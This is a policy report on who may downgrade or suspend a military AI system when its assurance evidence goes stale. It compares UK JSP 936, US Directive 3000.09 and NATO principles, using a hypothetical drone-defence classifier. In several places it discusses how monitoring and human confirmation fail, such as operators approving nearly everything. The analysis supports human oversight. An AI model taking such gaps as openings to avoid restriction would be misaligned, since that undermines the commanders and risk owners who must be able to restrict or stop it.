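# Authority to Downgrade or Suspend an AI System When Its Assurance Evidence Falls Short

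## What does it mean to decide in advance who can downgrade or suspend an AI system?

Authority to downgrade or suspend an AI system is the power to reduce what the system may do, or to take it out of use, when the evidence for it no longer justifies people's reliance on it. In defence, aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a failure can kill, programmes approve a system based on assurance evidence, which includes test results, analyses, reviews and service records. That evidence goes out of date as engineers retrain the model or adversaries change tactics, and a reviewer may find a mistake in an old calculation. Somebody then has to decide whether the system stays in use as it is. A programme can name that person and set the terms of the decision before the system enters service, or leave both to whoever is on duty when the problem appears. General policies on military AI and autonomous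 weapons, such as Britain's JSP 936 and the US DoD Directive 3000.09, form the background to that choice.

### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. The British armed forces use safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety alone. Under ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's guidance for its project teams, a safety case has to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment", so it cannot show that the system is safe in general. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) broadens the idea for the US Department of Defense, with the top-level claim that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life.

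A hypothetical battery shoots down small drones. Its image classifier, a model trained to sort camera images into categories, labels each object in view as a hostile drone, a friendly aircraft, a bird or unknown. One claim about the classifier might be that in daylight, within two kilometres, it labels friendly aircraft as hostile drones no more often than a stated rate. The evidence is the log of the trial flights. The argument is that those flights support a conclusion about next month's operations because the trial aircraft resembled the ones the battery will meet, the software is the same version, and there were enough flights for the measured rate to be reliable.

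A safety case needs both evidence and an argument that explains what the evidence shows. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* adopts the safety engineer Tim Kelly's point that an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained. Kelly adds that people tend to neglect the argument and pile up evidence. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and reaches a similar view. It concludes that for agentic systems, which pursue goals over many steps with tools and memory, the weakness is in the argument. The tests may satisfy every process requirement and still not justify a conclusion about how the system will behave in the field.

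The international standard ISO/IEC 15026, quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), also requires an assurance argument to state its assumptions explicitly. This is useful later because people can check whether the assumptions still hold. For example, somebody can check every morning that the software is still the same version.

### Roles, and moving between them

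A role is what a system may do, in which conditions, and with how much human confirmation. The battery's classifier has four possible roles, from the most dangerous to the least:

1. Autonomous engagement: once an operator has activated the battery, it fires by itself on objects that the classifier labels hostile.
2. Confirmed engagement: the classifier recommends a target and an operator confirms each shot.
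3. Cueing: the classifier only directs the operator's attention to an object, and the operator identifies it and decides what to do.
4. Shadow operation: the classifier runs on live images while nobody acts on its outputs. Engineers later compare its labels with what the objects turned out to be.

A system's role also includes the conditions it operates in. An operational design domain is the conditions, such as daylight and light rain, in which engineers have designed a system to work and shown that it does. Confirmed engagement at night is therefore a different role from confirmed engagement by day and needs its own evidence.

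The required level is the amount and quality of assurance evidence that must exist before anyone may use the system in a given role. It may include a statistical threshold, such as an upper limit on an error rate. A downgrade moves the system to a role in which its errors can do less harm. Suspension takes it out of use until a named authority permits its return, and withdrawal removes it with no plan to return it. Moving the classifier to shadow operation counts as a downgrade because it keeps running and producing evidence that may later justify restoring its old role.

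Software developers have begun to propose ladders of the same kind. *Soei* (2026) sets out five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code that a human applies to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent gains each level above the lowest for one class of task when its test scores meet that level's requirements. It loses the level automatically when a metric from regression tests or production data crosses its threshold.

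A downgrade can also leave a system's role unchanged in practice. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) insist that a degraded mode needs its own explicit boundary and should not be treated as normal operation with worse performance. Similarly, requiring an operator to confirm each engagement reduces the system's role only if the operator weighs the decision before confirming it. Richard and colleagues describe a command system that produces recommendations faster than its officers can weigh them. Once officers approve nearly everything, the system in effect makes the decisions, so the researchers want commanders to measure how often operators reject a recommendation and to record why.

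### Bad behaviour and insufficient evidence

If the classifier labels a friendly helicopter as a hostile drone, the crew will want to know why. The evidence may still meet the required level, though, because a single error may lie within the rate that the assurance case allowed. Now suppose that the battery moves to a coast where nobody has tested it, and six months pass without a visible mistake. Its evidence no longer supports its current role, because all of it was gathered inland against other aircraft and other birds.

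The second situation calls for action because an activity's owner bears the burden of proving that it is safe. The Military Aviation Authority takes this point from Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who investigated the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. A safety case resembles a legal case, but without the presumption of innocence. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) turns the same principle into a procedure for deployment decisions. The procedure records the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to deploy separately, and it never treats an unresolved claim as safe. Srivastava offers the method as a specification and has not yet tested whether it improves decisions.

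A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Yang and colleagues point out that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. If the coastal battery met three drones in six months, its record is almost no evidence of how it would perform in a busy sky. Under a rule triggered only by accidents, it would stay in autonomous engagement indefinitely.

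### How evidence falls short

Assurance evidence falls short most plainly when a test or a measurement in service contradicts a claim. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators, each of which ties a metric and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), crossing the threshold means that the linked claim is violated. A claim can also fail while its indicator stays within bounds.

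Evidence may also expire, or a change may invalidate it, without any bad result. Kapusta and colleagues say the assurance of a fielded system depends on its continued operation within scope, and they call for reassessment at regular intervals and after major changes. Less dramatic changes can matter too, and Yang and colleagues list sensor recalibration, a firmware update and a new group of users alongside replacement of the model. Srivastava would attach to each piece of evidence an expiry date, the exact configuration tested and the components it depends on, so that a new camera would invalidate the image tests but not the tests of the firing circuit.

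Some changes do not appear in the configuration record. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that maintains a picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next, carrying forward its own inferences along with the observations. This retained information changes the system's behaviour, but current practice prompts no new tests because the software version is the same. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots after certification, describes another such change, in which a system's model and scores stay constant while its environment drifts away from the one in which it was certified.

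Researchers disagree about how to respond when a system's operating conditions change. Eide and Holt reserve an immediate response for sudden exits from the operational design domain. They regard gradual drift as a defect in the baseline, which calls for recertification or a redrawn domain but no cut in the system's authority. Yang and colleagues allow for a downgrade whenever the operating domain changes. For a weapon, a downgrade seems better because recertification takes time, and in the meantime the battery would keep firing autonomously even though its tests no longer reflect its surroundings.

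The remaining shortfall is a fault in the argument. Suppose a reviewer finds that the test images came from the same flights as the training images. The classifier and the coast have not changed, and the recorded scores are accurate, but those scores never showed that the classifier could recognise an aircraft it had not seen before. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, listing the claim or evidence it attacks, its severity, the reviewers and their expertise, the conditions in which it applies, the planned mitigation and the risk that remains. ASEMS tells project teams to look for these flaws by trying to refute the safety case throughout the system's life. If counter-evidence undermines an accepted argument, the teams should question the whole case and may have to take the system out of service.

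Evidence can also fall short because the required level rises. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes machine-readable permits for high-risk AI, lists new regulatory thresholds among the grounds for suspending or revoking a permit, along with serious incidents, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, and changes beyond the approved scope.

A programme can set an expiry date years ahead and measure an error rate every month, but it cannot predict when someone will find a bad argument. A rule for bad arguments therefore has to start from a person's report, and it leads more naturally to a formal decision than to an automatic downgrade.

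### The parts of a complete rule

A rule settled in advance has seven parts. The entries for the battery are illustrations and come from no actual doctrine.

| Part | What it fixes | Example for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that starts a downgrade, a suspension or a formal decision on either | The rate of friendly aircraft labelled hostile exceeds the limit in the assurance case |
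| Source of the measurement | Who measures the condition, and from what data | A trials unit outside the battery scores recorded images each month |
| Decision-holder | The person or body entitled to order the downgrade or suspension | The air-defence commander of the sector |
| Default action | What happens if the decision-holder does nothing | The classifier moves from autonomous to confirmed engagement |
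| Deadline | How long the decision-holder has before the default takes effect | Two hours from the trials unit's report |
| Override | Who may keep the system in its present role despite the trigger, and on what terms | The next commander up, in writing, for 24 hours |
| Restoration | What must happen before the system returns to its former role | New trials meet the limit, and the risk owner (the official who formally accepts the remaining risk) signs |

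Existing guidance supplies most of these parts, but seldom together. Yang and colleagues come close to including them all, but omit an override. For every monitored condition, they require the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event. They also allow a system to resume only after someone has resolved the condition and renewed the system's authority. Kapusta and colleagues ask each programme to write down its protocols for monitoring, incidents and reassessment, but do not prescribe roles or responsibilities, so a programme could follow their framework without specifying who may suspend the system.

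ASEMS is strongest on overrides, which the others cover in little detail. If a safety case concludes that a system is not safe enough, the Duty Holder, the individual accountable for the risk to life, decides whether to use it anyway. Risks that remain unacceptable after every practicable reduction are referred to two-star level, roughly that of a major-general. Any agreement to run these risks is effectively an override, though it isn't called one, and must state in writing the circumstances and the reason, such as overriding military necessity. However, the passage sets no deadline for the Duty Holder's decision and doesn't specify what happens to the system until then.

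The default needs particular thought because it applies when people are absent, busy or unable to agree. Switching the system off, the obvious choice, is sometimes a bad one. A robot that is balancing or bearing a load can do harm by stopping, as Yang and colleagues note, and the crew of an air-defence battery that lost its classifier during a raid would have to search the sky by eye. The default in the table is therefore a smaller role for the system rather than a shutdown.

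The rules for restoring a system's authority need as much care as the rules for reducing it. In Eide and Holt's scheme, a system's worst confirmed performance limits its authority. If every low reading counted immediately and permanently, faulty sensors and careless evaluators would eventually produce lower and lower false readings, and the authority of any long-serving system would shrink towards zero. Eide and Holt therefore don't count a single low reading until a repeat observation or a check on its origin confirms it. Recertification then sets a new baseline and must include the confirmed failure as a test.

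### For and against deciding in advance

Time pressure is the most direct reason to settle these matters early. A commander under attack who must first work out whether a disputed trial report justifies a downgrade will probably leave the classifier as it is. Project schedules create similar pressure more slowly, and ASEMS warns project teams not to rush decisions on temporary limits in order to meet a milestone.

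Money already spent on a system may also affect the decision to suspend it. ASEMS is meant to help teams discover an inadequate system early, before they have put too much time and money into it. The procedure's concern is waste, and it offers no evidence that past spending biases later judgements about safety. But an official who must suspend a system a year after defending its budget has an evident motive to find the evidence sufficient, and that motive is weaker before the money is spent.

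Unclear responsibility may do more damage than either. Srivastava mentions the monitor that nobody owns, and Yang and colleagues warn that ambiguous shared control can leave each party expecting the other to act. In the battery, the manufacturer, the trials unit, the crew and the commander could all see the same bad figures and wait. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a defence white paper, finds that classical safety engineering has not settled who stays responsible once a system acts autonomously, which is a reason to name someone in advance.

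However, nobody can foresee every circumstance, and a threshold written in peacetime may be wrong for a war. Richard and colleagues say a primary unresolved issue is how much change in behaviour, and what kind, should prompt revalidation, rollback or decommissioning. False alarms are another difficulty. Eide and Holt expect any alarm for a rare pattern of failure to have poor accuracy, however the signals are combined, so they attach unreliable alarms to responses that cause little disruption. A rule-writer who is unsure of the threshold would be sensible to do the same and make the first step small.

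The other objection is that the rule may remove a capability when people need it most. Classical safety engineering favours systems that halt outside their tested limits, but *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* observes that some systems, especially manned aircraft, may have to keep working through a fault because losing the function could be catastrophic. Suspending the classifier may cause the battery's crew to miss a drone that hits a fuel store, but leaving it active on bad evidence may lead the battery to shoot down a friendly helicopter. Confirmed engagement keeps much of the classifier's usefulness at a lower risk, and the written override is for raids in which even that restriction would be too dangerous.

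## What do defence rules say about stopping or restricting an AI system?

British and American defence rules deal better with an AI system that misbehaves than with one whose evidence is out of date. Both countries require evidence before a system enters service, and both want people to be able to switch it off. But if a fielded system has done nothing visibly wrong and its tests no longer cover what it does, neither country's main policy requires its role to be reduced.

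The British policy, JSP 936, applies to AI throughout defence, from software that identifies targets to chatbots for personnel departments. The main American text, DoD Directive 3000.09, applies only to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. Other American rules and two sets of international principles cover some of what the directive leaves out.

### The British standard of evidence

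The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is Part 1 of Joint Service Publication 936, which all the ministry's staff must apply throughout a system's life. It uses "must" for duties and "should" for good practice. According to a cover note, many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

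The central rule on evidence, in paragraph 6, is that confidence in a system must be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". Risk owners must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence supports that confidence. The ministry supplies no scale of dependability, which is defensible because no single scale would suit both an air-defence classifier and a program that drafts job advertisements. But without one, two risk owners can read the same trial log and disagree, and neither has a written threshold to show a commander who wants to keep the system running.

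Programmes do have to set some thresholds themselves. Paragraph 76 requires them to define performance targets for the operating context and to show that the system meets them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces a person or an older machine, the team must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable, and may then try to show that the AI does at least as well. The team for the hypothetical air-defence battery could therefore start from the crew's error rate at telling drones from helicopters.

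JSP 936 also treats limits on a system as a source of assurance. Paragraph 75 requires measures that constrain a system's behaviour so that people can quantify the risk better. These measures may limit where the system operates, when it operates, or what it does. A team might confine the classifier to one block of airspace, to daylight, or to cueing. A programme could use the same limits to downgrade a system, but the ministry requires them as part of the design and does not require anyone to tighten them when the evidence weakens.

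Paragraph 206 is the one place where weak assurance alone rules out a system, because the ministry forbids the adoption of AI when the "assurance risk" is too great. This is the risk that lies in the assurance process itself, for instance because the requirements are imprecise or the system adapts. The paragraph does not address systems already in use. For AI bought from outside, paragraph 198 warns project teams that they may have to build extra assurance capacity to deal with shortfalls in the evidence. The remedy is more evidence, but the paragraph does not say how far anyone may rely on the system while the team collects it.

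Teams may also tailor the requirements. The ministry accepts that some AI applications cannot meet all of them, and in those cases the team must assess and manage the added risk. Tailoring is somewhat like an override, but it sets aside a requirement rather than a trigger. The two paragraphs on tailoring name no approving official and set no expiry date.

### When a British system must stop

Under the ministry's stopping rule (paragraph 91), if an AI system presents unacceptable ethical risks, its development or deployment must halt safely until people can manage those risks sufficiently. Risks count as unacceptable only when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. The paragraph gives the example of an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, which "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate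 level".

The rule is compulsory, covers every kind of AI within the policy's scope, and contains no exception for operational need. But it does not specify who must do the halting or which level of review is appropriate. The natural guess would be the level that originally approved the system.

A larger difficulty is that people need enough evidence to justify relying on a system under paragraph 6, but need evidence of danger to withdraw it under paragraph 91. When the evidence supporting a system lapses, reliance is no longer justified, but there may be no visible sign of the dangers that compel a halt. A risk owner could argue that an untested weapon is itself a catastrophic risk, and would sometimes be right, but a stopping rule should not depend on persuading a reluctant commander of this.

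Monitoring should at least reveal the problem. JSP 936 requires staff to track the AI's performance and to monitor the operational environment at a "contextually appropriate rate" to make sure the system remains within its operational design domain. Where AI supports risky decisions, an expert should check its outputs. Paragraph 181 requires procedures that keep the assurance valid when a team modifies the AI. After retraining, testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones, because a model can lose one ability while gaining another.

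When the battery moves to an untested coast, its context of use changes, so paragraph 58 requires the programme to re-examine how people control the system and who is accountable. The monitoring should show that the classifier is operating outside its trial conditions. The risk owner must then judge the evidence again and could well find it inadequate. But no paragraph sets a deadline for that judgement or specifies what the battery may do in the meantime, so it could remain in autonomous engagement.

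### Who could order the stop in Britain

JSP 936 is much clearer about who approves a system. Paragraph 88 ties the level of approval to a rating of ethical risk. Critical and severe risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to defence-wide bodies such as the Investments Approvals Committee. Moderate and minor risks stay within the relevant Top Level Budget organisation (one of the ministry's large budget-holding divisions), which may delegate them.

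The rating reflects residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every control is in place and works as intended. But a control can stop working without anyone noticing. For example, the battery's rating might be only moderate because an operator confirms each shot. If, after some months, the operators confirm everything they see, that control no longer works, and the battery's risk is now too high for the level that approved it. Paragraph 92 requires risk management throughout a system's life, and a new rating would send the case to a higher level, but someone first has to notice the change and ask for a new rating.

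Each Top Level Budget organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The RAISO must ensure that every AI project in their area has suitable assurance, and must create the roles and competencies the work needs. Where ethical risk competes with military effectiveness, the RAISO must ensure that people identify and manage the risks of the trade-off. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. Once a year, each organisation's executive board sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary a statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors can check.

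None of these duties comes with an express power to suspend a system. The ministry left the details of the role to Part 2 of JSP 936, which it has not released to the public. A RAISO who has accepted a risk could presumably withdraw that acceptance, but Part 1 does not settle whether the system would then have to stop. An annual statement is also too infrequent to trigger the suspension of a weapon in time.

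The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the progress of this work through the RAISOs, and says each component organisation had nominated one. The ministry also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021, whose experts scrutinise and challenge its policies. These arrangements provide for advice and reporting, and a worried engineer can contact a RAISO, but the nomination alone does not establish whether the RAISO can stop a commander from using the classifier.

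Duty holders, who belong to the ministry's older system for physical safety, have a stronger claim to that power. A senior duty holder heads an organisation, with operating and delivery duty holders beneath, and under JSP 936 all of them are expected to be involved in allocating the RAISO's responsibility. ASEMS already allows them to decide whether to use a system that fails its safety case, which must include the power to refuse it. A duty holder who concluded that nobody had shown the classifier to be safe on the coast could therefore withhold it or allow it only for cueing.

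That power depends on the duty holder receiving the right information. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 12* (2024) organises safety assurance into three lines of defence, with external assurance beyond them. An arrangement like this could give the duty holder a measurement from someone other than the system's operators.

The duty-holder system also leaves out some AI systems. Duty holders answer for risk to life, so a model that ranks officers for promotion may have no duty holder, however poor its evidence is. Paragraph 56 of JSP 936 also states that the operator and the duty holder are not solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour, because other people choose its data and design. This is fair to duty holders, but it means more people may each expect someone else to act, which is presumably why the ministry requires the governance chain to identify the responsible persons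 at every level.

### Applying JSP 936

Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow's June 2026 paper, *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, is a structured review of how practicable Part 1's requirements are. It identifies eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument. Others include human-AI interaction and the handling of ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow regard the policy as a foundation for governance that still needs methods, guidance and organisational capability. Their review covers the policy's text, not programmes' attempts to follow it, so it cannot show how often programmes fall short. It is consistent with the problem in paragraph 6, which requires risk owners to judge adequacy but gives them no measure of it.

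The Defence AI Centre, which gives the ministry technical direction on AI, has published some of the missing guidance in its *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. The law firm Burges Salmon thinks the handbook indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to design their systems and provide evidence about them. The firm also takes from it that risks change over a system's life and need continuous management. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that the ministry rewrite its contracts to suit the way AI works.

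### The American rule for weapons

In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", commits the department to build AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is a design requirement and does not oblige anyone to use that ability. Another principle, "reliable", calls for testing and assurance throughout a system's life within its defined uses. A system whose assurance has lapsed no longer satisfies "reliable", but the department did not connect the two principles, so "governable" does not require anyone to deactivate it.

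The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition) applies these principles to weapons. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It may therefore not cover a program that recommends targets to a headquarters but is not part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* objects to such boundaries and would treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

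In the directive's terms an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets, once activated, without further action by an operator. Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for development, and the under secretary for acquisition for fielding. Before fielding, the officials verify that:

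- testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action;
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- trained operators have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off;
- a monitoring regime exists to identify and address changes in the surroundings, the data inputs and the way people use it.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, although War on the Rocks reports that officials and commentators often cite it as if it did.

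The hypothetical battery would probably need no senior review. Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied installation against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. A battery that shoots down drones around a base qualifies, as long as an operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The exemption matters when evidence goes out of date. A weapon that has passed senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. For the exempt battery, the same changes would lead to more testing but not to senior review, unless the battery's purpose also moved outside the exemption.

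### Retesting, and what happens meanwhile

After the initial operational trials of any weapon within the directive's scope, testers must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. They also look for new operating states, meaning new conditions the system can enter. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order separate tests of each new state. A change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. A companion text, DoD Manual 5000.101, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

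The service that owns the weapon must also provide for monitoring that identifies and addresses when a change in the weapon's design or surroundings calls for more tests. This clause comes closest, of any in the two countries' main policies, to a trigger based on evidence, because it can apply without an accident or misbehaviour. It could apply, for example, if gulls and fishing boats replace the woodland birds in the classifier's view. The required response is more testing. The word "addresses" could also cover restricting the weapon in the meantime, but the directive does not require this.

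Testers may also struggle to keep pace with software changes. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer approved guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September. If AI lets developers revise a weapon's code more often, more revisions will need testing, and the weapon may operate for longer on old evidence. Richard and colleagues describe agentic systems whose memory alters their behaviour. Test evidence for these systems can become outdated even if no one revises the code.

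Under the directive, the under secretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for the risk and reliability of autonomy in weapons. However, the directive gives no values for these thresholds and specifies no consequence for a weapon that falls below one.

Combatant commanders, who direct American forces in a region or a function, have a duty that could fill part of the gap. They must use these weapons in ways consistent with how the weapons were designed, tested, certified and approved. On a strict reading, a commander who set up the battery on a coast the trials had not covered would breach that duty by leaving it in autonomous engagement, and could comply by reducing its role. The duty falls on an identifiable person and applies before any harm occurs. It is weak in practice because the commander has to know which conditions the trials covered, and nobody is required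 to warn the commander when the battery is operating outside those conditions.

Directive 3000.09 contains an automatic downgrade. A weapon must complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. The weapon moves from acting alone to acting with permission for that engagement, without an official having to order the change. The directive applies this rule only to single engagements, but the same logic could govern a whole role, with an expired test triggering the downgrade instead of an expired time limit.

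### The waiver

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review at the request of any one of the senior officials who conduct it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed this power in its March primer on the policy. The waiver is the directive's clearest override because the directive specifies who may request it and who may grant it. However, it allows a weapon to enter service without the review and does not address stopping one.

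The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver, does not require written reasons, and adds no limit on the weapon's role while the waiver lasts. A waiver removes only the senior review, so the separate duties of testing and monitoring still apply. But officials normally use that review to verify, among other things, that a monitoring regime exists before the weapon is fielded. Under a waiver, a weapon could enter service before any senior official had checked that it was being monitored. An expiry date would hardly hinder an emergency response and would make officials reconsider the waiver after the emergency had passed.

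### Permission to run, and reviews of software purchases

In the United States, an authorisation to operate is the formal permission to run an information system. A named official can grant it, attach conditions or deny it, based mainly on security risk, and is accountable for the result. Conditions resemble a reduced role because they let the system run within narrower limits. Directive 3000.09 has no similar provision for a weapon's performance after fielding.

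The difficulty is that the authorisation decision is about security. A classifier can be secure against intruders while its image tests are two years old and come from the wrong landscape. Unless the conditions of authorisation mention the age and coverage of those tests, the authorising official has no particular reason to ask about them. A programme could add such conditions, which would give it a working way to stop or restrict the system without creating a new office.

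The rules for buying software do not fill this gap either. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) uses a scenario to examine how well the Software Acquisition Pathway, one of the Pentagon's purchasing routes, and its surrounding policies would support a project team. The study finds explicit support for testing and assurance but only partial support for human oversight. The policies offer meaningful guidance on accountability, limits on intended use and governability, but they do not build these into the review gates or the standard decision criteria. A team can therefore pass every gate without deciding who could restrict the system later. One scenario cannot represent every programme, but the finding should apply more widely because it concerns what the policies contain. Military Standard 882E, which the directive cites for system safety, links the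 amount of scrutiny to how much control software has over a hazard.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the US Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the department met it. A new edition could change the reviews, the retesting and the waiver.

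People disagreed about what the revision should do. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quoted the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the senator warned against shorter testing, weaker safeguards or less room for human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favoured updating the definitions over wholesale change. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. An annual review could help with stale evidence if it covered the evidence for fielded weapons, but the order, as reported, concerns the wording of the policy.

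According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also requires the government to write contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. There is a good case for this, because a company that could turn off an air-defence classifier during a raid would hold a power that belongs to commanders. But the vendor is often the first to discover that a test was faulty, and its engineers would then have to persuade an official before they could withdraw the software. How well this worked would depend on whether anyone had named that official and given them a time limit.

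In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress separately created a steering committee through which senior Pentagon officials are to form policy on evaluating AI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. In June the Senate's armed services committee approved provisions for the following year's bill that stress human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, adds that the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October. The chain of command may therefore change, and authority assigned today might soon need to be reassigned.

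### NATO and the Political Declaration

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use for AI in Defence, adopted in 2021, include governability in nearly the American form. Allies should be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a legally non-binding, US-led statement that other governments have endorsed, contains a very similar safeguard. Both texts leave each government to decide who would deactivate a system.

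NATO may eventually go beyond principles. JSP 936 records that the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A certificate could carry an expiry date and conditions of use, which principles cannot, but its effect would depend on what happened to a system once its certificate expired.

### The rules against the seven parts

The table compares these texts with the seven parts of a complete rule. The last column groups the American principle of governability with its NATO and international counterparts because all three follow the same formula.

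| Part | JSP 936, Part 1 | Directive 3000.09 | Governability principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unacceptable ethical risk, such as behaviour outside acceptable bounds | A change in design or surroundings that calls for more tests | Unintended behaviour |
| Source of the measurement | Monitoring at an appropriate rate, by nobody in particular | Monitoring by the owning service, together with the research and testing officials | None |
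| Decision-holder | None for a halt; the risk owner judges the evidence | None for a halt; commanders must keep use consistent with testing | None |
| Default action | None, although staff must take a misbehaving system out of use | None for the weapon's role; a single engagement ends or waits for the operator | None |
| Deadline | None | None | None |
| Override | None for a halt; teams may tailor requirements after assessing the risk | None for a halt; the Deputy Secretary may waive the senior review | None |
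| Restoration | Review at the appropriate level | None for a halted weapon; new approval if a reviewed weapon changes substantially | None |

None of the defence rules in the table sets a deadline. This matters because a default action cannot take effect without one. JSP 936 comes close to a default by requiring staff to remove a misbehaving system from use, but the system stays in use if nobody acts.

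Most of the triggers respond to behaviour or harm. Directive 3000.09 is the exception, and it orders a test. None of the texts prescribes a downgrade for insufficient evidence. The British halt is a suspension, and the international formula refers to disengaging or deactivating a system. Both give little indication that a system might keep working in a role its evidence still supports. A commander who can choose only between full use and none has a strong reason to delay the decision.

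The drafters had some reason to rely on behaviour. A crew can see a missile fly at the wrong aircraft, but only an analyst can see that a confidence interval no longer applies. War also constantly makes evidence out of date. JSP 936 acknowledges that a fast-moving operating environment may leave considerable uncertainty, and requires risk owners to understand that uncertainty and communicate the resulting risks. If every gap in the evidence forced a suspension, an army might lose the use of much of its AI in the first week of a campaign. This is a good argument against automatic suspension, but a much weaker one against a modest downgrade that a named commander can override in writing for a day.

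Programmes can act before either government rewrites its policy. JSP 936 lists through-life monitoring and how deviations and waivers will be agreed among the typical objectives of the planning stage, and a British team could add its triggers, deadlines and smaller roles to the same plan. In the United States, the three officials who review a weapon before fielding must verify that its monitoring regime will identify and address changes. They could refuse to approve a regime that detects a change but leaves the weapon in the same role until tests are run, however long that takes.

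## How does a smaller role reduce the evidence a system needs?

Moving a system to a smaller role makes up for missing evidence only if the smaller role needs less evidence or makes errors less harmful. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, applies this idea by requiring programmes to do more analysis and testing when software has more control over dangerous equipment. If a programme leaves some of that work undone, it must record the gap as a risk, and an official of a specified rank must accept that risk. DoD Directive 3000.09 cites the standard but sets no such consequence for missing evidence.

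The procedure also treats software as less dangerous when a person has to complete or approve its actions. Experiments and accidents suggest that this holds for some crews in some conditions, so a programme has to show that it holds for its own crew.

### The edition in force

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* dates from May 2012. The department issued an amended version, Change 1, on 27 September 2023, and a standards catalogue lists it as current (GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023)). According to Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023), the amendments mainly add the reduction of civilian harm to the standard's aims and requirements. None of the amendments it lists affects the tables for software.

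A larger revision may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The Air Force would draft a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, only if a joint working group recommended it and the department's standardization council approved.

### Severity, control and the work required

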